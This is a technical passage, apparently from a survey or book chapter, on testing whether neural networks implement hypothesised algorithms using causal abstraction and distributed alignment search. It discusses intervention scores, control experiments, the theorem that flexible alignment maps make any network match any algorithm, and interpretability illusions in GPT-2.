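Tree positions were among the hypotheses. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues approximated the activations at the full stop after sentences with varied grammar, then checked whether a separately trained decoder could rebuild each sentence from the approximation. One set of roles gave each word's path to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree, and another gave its position counted from both ends of the sentence. The counting roles did substantially better in all seven models. The comparison somewhat favours word order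 because the decoder had to reproduce the sentence word for word, and it provides little evidence about what the models themselves use.

In a second experiment, without the decoder, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the approximation at the input tokens in every layer, then let the model answer. Three of the six tasks involved changing the grammar of a sentence, for example by making it passive. On these tasks, roles such as "adjective modifying the object" worked better than word order. Across all six tasks, which also included arithmetic, logic and code, accuracy with task-specific roles stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

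They also edited the structure directly. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as object adjective and added the term for "polite" as subject adjective. The edit succeeded if the model then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In a task that put sentences into the present tense, such edits succeeded in 98% of tests for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. The mean success rate over 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90%. Edits that respected word order but not sentence structure did poorly.

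This method fits its vectors to the activations, whereas DAS trains for successful interventions. The edits are therefore a separate test, so the results are harder to explain by a flexible search. They are good evidence that GPT-OSS-20b uses grammatical positions in these tasks.

They are not evidence for inner nodes like those in natural logic. The vectors f_i stand for input words, and each word contributes its own term to the sum, so the formula has no separate term for the meaning of "polite tourists". It also has no separate term for the product in an expression such as 7 + −6 * 3, yet the model solved nearly as many of these problems from the approximation. The model evidently doesn't need a finished product stored at the input tokens, and may compute it at later ones.

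## Do the tests pass when the tree is present and fail when it is absent?

Nobody knows how the trained networks in the previous sections work without relying on the test, so their IIA scores can't show how often the test is wrong. To measure that, researchers need some networks designed to contain the tree and others that cannot contain it.

### A network with the tree built in

The hand-built equality network is the simplest case where the tree is certainly present. In the full version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the objects are three shapes and each shape is a pair of numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The first layer has eight units. If the left pair consists of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the first four units hold

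$$\max(a_1-b_1,0),\quad \max(a_2-b_2,0),\quad \max(b_1-a_1,0),\quad \max(b_2-a_2,0).$$

These four values are all zero exactly when the two shapes match. The other four units work the same way for the right pair. The alignment assigns units 1 to 4 to the left node and units 5 to 8 to the right node. It leaves out the second layer, which only prepares the final comparison.

In the worked example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The swap copies the right-hand node's value from the source run into the base run.

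| Run | Units 1–4 | Units 5–8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | False |
| Source input | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | False |
| Base input after the swap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | True |

The tree also predicts True, because the base's left pair and the source's right pair both match. The table corrects the output labels, which the published formula reverses. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked this network exhaustively, using 13,122 single swaps and 531,441 double swaps.

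Because every weight of this network is known, one can also calculate what wrong alignments would score. The raw IIA is hard to read on its own, since many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), a study of whether transformers pick up the hidden rules behind a task, corrects its DAS scores with the formula

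$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the share of predictions that come true without any swap. A location with no influence on the output then scores 0, and a perfect alignment scores 1. The table applies this to left-node swaps over all 6,561 pairs of inputs, for which the baseline is 5/9.

| Units tested as the left node | IIA | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
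| Units 1–4 (the correct alignment) | 100% | 1 |
| Units 1 and 3 (half of the node) | 78% | 0.50 |
| A unit with no influence on the output | 56% | 0 |
| All eight units | 56% | 0 |
| Units 5–8 (the right node) | 51% | −0.11 |

Units 1 and 3 compare only the first number of each shape. Swapping in their values from the source fails when the base pair differs and the source pair matches, because the base's second numbers still differ. The swap succeeds in every other case. An intermediate score can therefore mean that the alignment covers only part of the right location.

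The correct alignment was known in advance, so these figures calibrate the score but don't show whether gradient descent would have found that alignment.

### Planting a tree by training

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and other colleagues introduced in 2022, produces larger networks with a known structure. It uses the same error as DAS, but the researcher chooses the location of each inner node in advance. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights, rather than the locations, until the swaps give the predicted answers.

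Suppose the researcher wants the first eight units of a layer to hold the left equality. One training example copies the values of those units from the run on the source input (D,D,E,F) into the run on the base input (A,B,C,C), and has the label True. A network that ignores the units will output False, and training on that error adjusts the weights towards using them. When the base and source are identical, the swap changes nothing, so the pair trains the network on the ordinary task. If the error reaches its minimum on every possible pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment.

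However, the training controls only what happens when someone swaps the chosen locations. The network may keep spare copies of an equality elsewhere, as in the earlier example that passed all single swaps but failed some double swaps. A benchmark would then mark a search as wrong for finding a copy that the network uses.

*InterpBench* (2024) deals with this by using a strict version of the training, which also trains the network to keep components outside the planted structure from affecting its output. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers trained this way and tests methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that produce the answer. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a method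 that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

*InterpBench* did not test DAS. Its planted nodes sit in whole components, such as attention heads, so finding them requires no rotation. The paper leaves planting nodes in subspaces, which would allow a test of DAS, to future work. It therefore does not estimate how often DAS misses an inner node that is present. Results from the trained equality networks suggest that such misses occur, since the separate search for the left equality apparently missed the best rotation.

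According to *InterpBench*, a method that fails on these transformers will not give faithful results on the most capable models either. Success on these transformers is weaker evidence that a method will work on those models. Strict training places each node in its own component, which nothing in ordinary training encourages, and a method might succeed only because the nodes are separated this way.

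### Networks that have learned nothing

The opposite check uses networks that cannot contain the tree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues froze networks with random weights, which scored 50% on hierarchical equality. They kept the input at 16 numbers, four per object, and varied the width of the hidden layer. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

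Geiger, Wu and colleagues had expected this, because more neurons give the search more random structure to work with. A calculation shows how quickly useful structure appears by chance. A random neuron in the first layer responds to a weighted sum of all 16 input numbers. To help with the left equality, it should respond mainly to the difference w − x, which accounts for 4 of the 16 dimensions. If every direction of the weights is equally likely, the probability that at least a share t of a neuron's total squared weight falls on that difference is

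$$(1-t)^7+7t(1-t)^6.$$

The table gives the number of such neurons to expect in layers of different widths.

| Width of the layer | At least half on w − x | At least three quarters on w − x |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 2 |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 21 |

A layer as wide as the input rarely contains a neuron that mostly compares w with x, while a layer a hundred times wider should contain a couple. DAS can also add up many weaker neurons, so these numbers illustrate the trend but don't predict the score.

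The equality must be detectable, and the swap must also change the output in the right cases. A wide layer again has more directions to choose from. A swap mixes two runs, so it can create activations that no input produces. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every ordinary input may therefore still change its answer after a swap.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that "DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This fits the small networks but not the wide ones, which couldn't solve the task but gave the tree's answers more often after swaps than before. Whether DAS constructed this behavior or only found a mechanism that was already there by accident, a researcher who reads a high IIA as evidence that a network computes the tree would be wrong.

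The result does support the narrower conclusion that a rotation can't produce the match when the layer is about as wide as the input. That covers the main equality experiment, where the layers were exactly as wide as the input. It doesn't cover BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, because the random networks were tested only on hierarchical equality. For Alpaca, the random-weight control by Wu and colleagues scored little better than always giving the most frequent answer. Alpaca's layers are far wider than those of the equality networks, but every token also enters the model as 4,096 numbers. Whether a rotation can produce the match may therefore depend on the layer's width relative to the input rather than its absolute width.

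Sutter and colleagues also tested networks during training, using alignment maps of varying flexibility. They found that wider layers and larger intervention sizes improved the fit for both the left-equality and the both-equalities algorithms. In untrained networks, alignments were easier to find in later layers, but in trained networks, rotations fit best in layer 1 and less well after it. The layer where a score peaks is therefore another clue to whether training produced that score.

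The first-object algorithm also fit the networks during the first half of training, especially in layer 3, but the fit weakened in the second half. The networks may have briefly relied on the first object, or the search may have exploited partly trained weights. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so a fit found partway through training is weak evidence about which algorithm the trained network will use.

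Random weights are also a lenient test in one respect. If a network solves the task by another route, its activations relate to the answer in an orderly way, and a search may be able to exploit them more than random ones. To test this harder case, a researcher could use interchange intervention training to plant the first object w at a chosen location, then run DAS there for the left equality. On balanced pairs, the score should stay near 50%. A score well above that would mean the search was finding a tree in a network built to follow a different algorithm.

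### Controls for networks that have learned the task

For a trained model whose algorithm is unknown, researchers have to vary the test instead. The table lists five ways of doing so.

| Control | False positive it reveals | False positive it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New search with arbitrary labels | The search can fit labels that mean nothing | The location holds copies of the inputs, and later layers compare them |
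| Finished swap scored on unrelated answer words | The swap disturbs the output in general | The swap pushes one trained answer word over the other |
| Finished swap scored on new words for the same distinction | The swap affects only the trained words | The network responds to the direction but doesn't normally use it |
| New inputs | The search has memorized its training pairs | The swap steers the answer on every input of the same kind |
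| Smaller intervention size | A large subspace holds copies of the inputs | One direction is enough to steer the answer |

The first control comes from work on probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a probe a second time on arbitrary labels. If the probe does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the network. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2024, applied the same control to interventions.

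For hierarchical equality with three shapes, the researcher could assign a random True or False to each of the nine possible left pairs in place of its equality. The altered algorithm would compare that value with the right equality, and the researcher would run DAS on it with the same layer, intervention size and number of examples. The gap between the real and altered algorithms' scores would show how much of the fit depends on the real tree. However, a layer that merely copies w and x would still pass. Large swaps there succeed for the real equality, because later layers compare the objects, and fail for the random values, because no later layer maps the objects to those values.

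In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used controls that need no second search. They studied grammar in four language models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. One task was number agreement, where "The man near the cabinet" calls for "is" and "The men near the cabinet" calls for "are". The structure of this task is much simpler than a tree, with a single inner node for the subject's number. For each layer and position, DAS learned one direction along which a swap should turn "is" into "are".

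They then applied the finished swaps to other tests. In one, they kept the sentence beginnings but replaced the answer words with unrelated ones, such as "dog" for the singular and "run" for the plural. In another, they applied a swap learned for one grammatical pattern to a different pattern. The swaps should fail in both of these controls, and they were significantly less effective there than when transferred to the same pattern in another language. In a third test, the answer words were new but still grammatical, such as a different pair of verbs for a swap trained on "is" and "are". The swaps broadly remained more effective in this test than in the controls.

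The failure on "dog" and "run" is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how flexible the search is, because DAS never trained on those words. A direction that only raised the probability of "are" over "is" would also have no effect on "dog" and "run". The success on new grammatical words is better evidence, because we wouldn't expect such a direction to affect them.

Each of these searches used at most 400 training examples (100 steps of four). In the smallest Llama model that Boguraev and colleagues tested, layers are 2,048 wide, so even an intervention on a single direction, the smallest possible, has 2,047 free parameters. With more parameters than examples, a search could overfit, so the result depends on the 100 new pairs on which they scored each swap.

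New inputs matter most for large searches. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a large search that failed. It trained Boundless DAS to change the carry in four-digit addition, using pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the ordinary one in a single digit. For example, 1213 + 1315 is 2528, and copying in a carry from the units column of another sum should change this to 2538. A location without influence can't score by luck, because every swap is supposed to change the answer.

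| Version of the model | Problems used for tuning | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| After full post-training | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The search failed even on the problems used to choose the best run, so memorization doesn't explain the failure. The figures on new problems would fit one success and eight successes in a set of only 64, so the two versions may differ by just seven problems. The result shows that a learned rotation with many coordinates doesn't automatically produce a high score in a language model. It is unclear whether the negative result is correct, because nobody built a carry into this model. The model might compute the carry at another location, or in a form that no rotation isolates.

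The results of reducing the intervention size are similarly ambiguous. The equality networks' lower scores at small sizes could mean that the larger subspace was partly copying inputs, or that the network does compute equality but spreads it over more than one direction. Repeating the decomposition test at each size, searching for the difference w − x as well as for w, would help distinguish these explanations.

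## Can a flexible enough alignment make any network match any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search restricts the alignment map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction requires only that the map be invertible. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The equality network would then match the both-equalities tree and the first-object algorithm equally well, so a match would give no information about how the network works.

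### The five assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions on one or more nodes, including those that copy a value from a run that already contains a swap. It assumes the following.

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and digital images but not for objects made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
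3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there are some activations that would make the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. Each node of the algorithm gets its own coordinate, in an order that respects which nodes depend on which, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, even though ReLU can erase differences between inputs by replacing all negative numbers with zero. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero when weights are drawn from a continuous range. They also checked trained equality networks and found no two inputs with the same activations.

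The third assumption can fail in models with very large vocabularies because the last layer may be unable to rank some words first, though this seems to be rare. An exact match requires the fifth assumption, because when the source input is identical to the original input, the swap gives the network's ordinary answer.

### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. For a layer that holds one inner node, it works like this:

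1. List the activations that the layer takes on each possible input. Each entry belongs to exactly one input.
2. Choose new coordinates in which every single coordinate identifies the entry. One real number is enough for this, because there are more real numbers than entries in the list.
3. Assign one coordinate to the inner node. After a swap, this coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No ordinary input produces such a mixture.
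4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for this base and source.
5. Translate the mixture back into activations for which the network gives that answer, using different activations for each mixture so that the map stays invertible.

There are always enough activations for the last step. If the network clearly gives an answer at one point, it gives the same answer throughout a small region around that point, and the region contains more points than the list can use.

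The construction is easier to see in a toy network that accepts only four inputs and has one layer with two neurons. The network simply stores the answer for each input, and the first neuron holds that answer as 1 for True or −1 for False. The second neuron holds a serial number that the rest of the network ignores.

| Serial number | Input | Left pair | Right pair | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
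| 1 | (A,A,B,B) | matches | matches | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (A,B,C,D) | differs | differs | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (A,A,B,C) | matches | differs | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | (A,B,C,C) | differs | matches | (−1, 4) |

Suppose the map sends the activations for input n to (n, n), and the first coordinate is assigned to the left equality. Copying that coordinate from input 3 into the run on input 4 gives (3, 4). The left pair of input 3 and the right pair of input 4 both match, so the tree predicts True. The map therefore translates (3, 4) back into the activations (1, 34). No input produces these activations, and the network outputs True for them. Copying from input 2 instead gives (2, 4). The left pair of input 2 differs, so the tree predicts False, and the map therefore translates (2, 4) back into (−1, 24).

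After the same treatment of all twelve mixtures, the network passes all 16 swaps. With linear swaps, it could pass at most 12, for the same reason that the last layer of the equality networks could not exceed 75%.

The network never compares two objects. Whoever writes the map must evaluate the tree to choose the sign for each mixture, so the map encodes the tree. To make the first coordinate hold the right equality instead, we only have to change some signs. For example, (2, 4) would then go to (1, 24), because the two objects differ in both the left pair of input 4 and the right pair of input 2.

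The toy map also doesn't cover a fifth input. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs complete information about the network and its inputs, which makes it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from a sample of inputs or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

### Reversible networks as alignment maps

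To find out what gradient descent can learn, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible network. Each of its blocks splits the activations into two halves, u and v, and computes

$$u'=u+F(v),\qquad v'=v+G(u'),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. One can always undo the block by subtracting G(u′) from v′ to recover v, and then F(v) from u′ to recover u. F and G can therefore be as complicated as the researcher likes. More blocks, or wider networks for F and G, make the map more flexible.

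They compared three kinds of map on trained hierarchical equality networks, with ten blocks in the reversible one.

| Alignment map | IIA for both equalities and for left equality | IIA for first object |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (swaps whole neurons) | Generally the lowest | About 50% |
| Orthogonal (as in DAS) | Substantially lower in layer 3 than in layer 1 | About 50% |
| Reversible network | Nearly perfect in all three layers | About 50% |

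With reversible maps, the scores no longer differed between layers. The 75% limit in layer 3 holds only for linear swaps, because a reversible map can compare the two truth values itself and write activations that give the right answer, so its near-perfect score there isn't evidence that the network still keeps the two equalities separate. Using reversible maps also removes the drop seen in the linear score, which was a clue to where the network combines the equalities.

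IIA for the first-object algorithm stayed near 50%, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map, at least for inputs that can be listed. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limited capacity of the reversible network. With 1.28 million training interventions, IIA never exceeded 55% even on the training set. With only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on the training set, so the map could memorize a small sample but not fit the general rule. They suspect that the rule is hard to fit because recovering the object w requires distinguishing inputs with the same two equality values, which the trained network places very close together.

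So a reversible map of this size does exclude some algorithms, but that result depends on the size the researcher chose. Nobody knows which size would separate the algorithms a network uses from those it doesn't.

### High scores without the algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also applied their maps to equality networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in layer 1, compared with 50% by chance. Simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too as training progressed.

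The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they fail its fifth assumption. They can still score well because the test consists of swaps between different inputs, and the score doesn't include the network's ordinary answers. The map can send each mixture of base and source to activations that happen to give the predicted answer. This false positive is easy to catch, because a researcher would notice that a random network can't do the task.

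A network that solves the task in a different way is a harder case, and Sutter and colleagues built some. Their task had three pairs of objects. If p, q and r say whether the first, second and third pair match, the correct answer is

$$(p\wedge q)\vee(q\wedge r)=q\wedge(p\vee r),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The two sides describe different trees. The left-hand tree has the inner nodes p ∧ q and q ∧ r, and the right-hand tree has q and p ∨ r. The researchers used interchange intervention training to plant one of the trees in the second layer of a network, then tested the network for both.

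Suppose only the first pair of the base input matches, and a swap sets q to True. The right-hand tree predicts True, because p ∨ r is True. If no pair matches, the same swap should leave the answer at False. But p ∧ q and q ∧ r are False for both base inputs, so a layer that held only these two values could not give different answers.

Linear maps distinguished the trees. They fitted the tree planted in the network almost perfectly, while the absent tree reached an IIA of about 0.75 in networks with the left-hand tree and about 0.65 in networks with the right-hand tree. A location with no influence would score 0.50 in this design, so the absent tree scored above that baseline even with linear maps. With reversible maps, both trees fitted, with almost no difference between them.

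This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the random networks provide, because these networks answered more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly and the researchers knew which tree they had planted. A possible explanation is that activations retain traces of the input that later layers hardly use, and that a flexible map can amplify them.

Smaller reversible maps may still be informative. In networks trained on the same task without a planted tree, a single block with a hidden width of 4 was enough for a near-perfect fit to the left-hand tree. The right-hand tree never fitted perfectly in the second layer at any block width. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the right-hand tree may not describe these networks.

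### Random language models and new names

The second main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models with public copies from many stages of training. The task was to predict who receives something. After "Ana and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm has one inner node, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. Replacing this node's value with ABAB from another sentence changes the algorithm's answer from "Ana" to "Ben".

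Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on a million interventions, assigning half of a middle layer's coordinates to the node. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. After training, the two smallest scored lower than this, possibly because their activations had collapsed towards a few directions.

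The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a map with eight blocks achieved near-perfect IIA at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two blocks reached perfect IIA later in training. The linear map's IIA tracked the model's ability much more closely and was near-perfect only in the fully trained model.

The researchers then trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. They could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the reversible map remained perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well. The random model's earlier map had apparently learned how particular names appear in the activations, much like the serial numbers in the toy network.

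Testing on new names therefore exposed the false positive here, but new inputs don't always help. In the equality experiments, every test already used fresh random objects, and the random networks still scored above 80%. The map had evidently learned something that held for any objects drawn from the same range. New inputs are informative only if they differ from the old ones in a way the map could not have been fitted to.

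A failed search is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest model, they found no working map for one copy, even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to poor training of the map. With the smallest random model, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly falling, so anyone who stopped the search early would have concluded that no alignment existed.

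### Why not allow only linear maps?

Restricting the alignment to linear maps would remove most of these false positives, but some networks store information in a form that no linear map can separate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an example from Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks added up one vector per symbol. Each vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues called these layered codes "onions".

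A made-up example shows why a rotated linear swap fails on an onion representation. Suppose symbols A and B have perpendicular directions, and the first symbol in a sequence has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. AB is then stored as (1, 0.1) and BA as (0.1, 1). Copying the first symbol from BA into AB should give BB, which is stored as (0, 1.1). But the swap can only reach points on the circle whose diameter runs from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1). BB lies outside this circle, and the nearest point on it is (0.1, 1), the code for BA, so the best such swap copies the second symbol along with the first. A non-linear map could find the larger component, set it aside and then read the smaller one.

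The evidence for such codes in large language models is weaker. Sutter and colleagues point to work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, so a linear swap of two coordinates can transfer the encoded day. Geiger and colleagues knew of no work showing that a pretrained large language model uses a non-linear code for a value with a causal role.

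Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A search limited to linear maps may miss steps that a network computes, while a search with unrestricted maps finds steps that it doesn't. They see no principled way to choose a level of restriction between these extremes.

Two very small networks illustrate the problem. In the earlier example of non-linear storage, two neurons held a and a·t. Later layers used t, but no rotation could isolate it. A simple non-linear map can isolate t by flipping the sign of the second neuron's value whenever the first neuron's value is negative.

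Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that computes the left equality in one place and the complete answer in another, then outputs the answer. The output never uses the stored left equality. If we again write True as 1 and False as −1, the answer is the product of the two equalities, so the same sign-flipping map turns the circuit's two values into the left and right equalities.

With the base input (A,B,C,C), the circuit stores (−1, −1), because the left pair differs and the answer is False. The map turns this into (−1, 1), which correctly encodes that only the right pair matches. The source input (D,D,E,F) becomes (1, −1). Replacing the base's left value with the source's gives (1, 1), which maps back to (1, 1), and the circuit outputs True, matching the tree's output under the same swap.

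The circuit passes every such swap, on any input. The map is equally simple in both networks and works on new inputs in both, so we can't tell from its simplicity or generalization that the circuit's output ignores the left equality. Overwriting the first value without using the map does show this, because the circuit's answer never changes. If we allowed only linear maps, we would reject the tree for this circuit, but we would also miss t in the other network.

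### The earlier dispute over probes

Researchers who used probes faced a similar problem, since a powerful probe can do the computation itself and a weak one can miss information the network contains.

An intervention test requires an alignment map to read a value from the network and also to write activations that the network's later layers turn into the predicted answer. The theorem shows that this second requirement doesn't rule out any algorithm if the map is flexible enough, because the map can always produce some activations that lead to that answer.

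Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from the probing literature. Researchers can use Hewitt and Liang's control with arbitrary labels, report the probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measure how compactly the probe can describe the labels. Sutter and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved because, with each remedy, researchers must still decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth.

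Their Pythia results suggest how such a measure might work for alignment maps. One could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. The random model needed a map with many blocks, whereas the fully trained model needed only one or two, and a linear map came close. But the number of blocks is only a rough measure of complexity, and the linear map sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say that, given these results, they lean towards the linear hypothesis for this task but cannot justify this formally.

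Another option is to limit how far a map may stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A similar limit on non-linear alignment maps could stop them from magnifying tiny traces of the input. It would not rule out the sign-flipping map, which preserves all lengths.

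### Which translations count?

Philosophers had an earlier version of this debate, about what it means for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early proposal was that the object's states must correspond to the states of a computational model, with matching transitions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that this condition is almost trivial to meet. If a rock never returns to exactly the same state, one can label its successive states with the steps of any program, and the transitions will match.

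David Chalmers answered that the labels must also correctly describe what the object would have done under different conditions, and that separate parts of the model must correspond to separate parts of the object. A rock labelled after the fact fails this test because the labels don't describe how it would have responded to a different input.

Interchange interventions meet Chalmers's demands in spirit, since they test what would happen if one part had a different value. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Even with the causal requirements in place, every suitable network implements every algorithm, because what counts as a part depends on the map, which is unrestricted.

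They respond by defining implementation relative to a permitted class of maps. A network implements an algorithm relative to a class if some map in the class re-expresses the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. The claim that the equality network computes both equalities is then incomplete without the qualifier "under rotations of a layer". The theorem shows that any network matches any algorithm when all invertible maps are permitted, but it does not imply this for rotations.

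This definition makes the assumption explicit but leaves open which class of maps to use. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept even unrestricted maps as a minimal notion of implementation, because a successful map lets someone control the network, for example by making it behave as if the left equality had changed. They add that not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs and how it will change with further training.

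They give the example of a child who has learned the equality task with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A map fitted only to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. For language models, they cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that inner values located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. A variant of the price-range task, for example, could state the price in Turkish lira.

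Prediction is a better standard than the existence of a map, and the Pythia test with new names is a simple way to check it. However, Geiger and colleagues understate how easily flexible maps can be learned when they write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. That was true of the first-object algorithm, but reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for the equality tree, for both trees in the planted networks and for random language models.

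Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code. Even linear maps may be too flexible, since *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations can also fit features that play no causal role in the network.

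## Can a linear alignment report an inner step that the network does not use?

A linear swap can mislead even in a layer with only two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 when the input has some property and −3 when it does not, but no later layer uses this coordinate. The output depends only on the second coordinate, and is True when that coordinate is above zero and False when it is below. The second coordinate is −1 on every input, so the network always outputs False.

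Take (−3, −1) as the base activations and (3, −1) as the source activations. Swapping either coordinate by itself leaves the output at False. But DAS may also choose the direction at 45 degrees to both, u = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along it gives

$$h^{*}=h_b+\big(u\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,u=(-3,-1)+(3,3)=(0,2).$$

The output becomes True, as if the network stored the property in an inner node and passed its value on. The two inputs differ by 6 in the first coordinate. The swap reads and writes along the diagonal, so it puts half of this difference into the second coordinate. The first coordinate still plays no part in the network's ordinary computation.

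The reverse swap gives (0, −4), and the output stays False, again as predicted. The swap fails only when both inputs have the property, because it then changes nothing and the network answers False. IIA on balanced pairs is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for a location with no influence. The problem is visible in this network's answers without any swap, but it is harder to detect in a network that solves the task by another route.

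### A direction through an idle part of GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this effect an interpretability illusion. Their small example does solve its task, which is to copy a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3.$$

The network ignores h₁. A nonzero h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is zero on every input, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. Only h₃ carries the number to the output. Swapping h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead produces the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The diagonal swap works for any two numbers, so it has a perfect IIA even though it leaves out h₃, the only unit the network uses.

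To find the effect in a real model, they used GPT-2 small and a task like the earlier one with Ana and Ben, where the correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to predict the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

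Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for the name's position inside this feed-forward part, then trained it again on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed on average, and how often the model switched to the other name. Removing more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

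| Location | What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| | Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | Direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

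The feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix reduces them to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which cannot affect the output. Removing the null-space component of the DAS direction removed most of the direction's effect, even though that component has no influence when the network runs on ordinary inputs. Swapping the entire feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the right answer.

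The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so the "ignored part" there is the part that the three heads that pick the name don't read. Removing it made little difference. The direction DAS found also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes those heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found a believable direction in the residual stream and a doubtful one in the other location, using the same training objective.

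Overfitting doesn't explain the doubtful direction's effect, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Searches over 100 dimensions showed the same effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect on the answer after replacing the feed-forward weights with random matrices. They conclude that such directions probably exist in any feed-forward layer between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where changing activations along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

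They also consider a more favourable reading, in which the feed-forward part really contains two directions for the name's position whose effects cancel. Swapping along one of them would then reveal a real mechanism that swapping the whole part hides. They think this is unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact in many layers, and because the effect doesn't depend on what the layer has learned.

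### The reply

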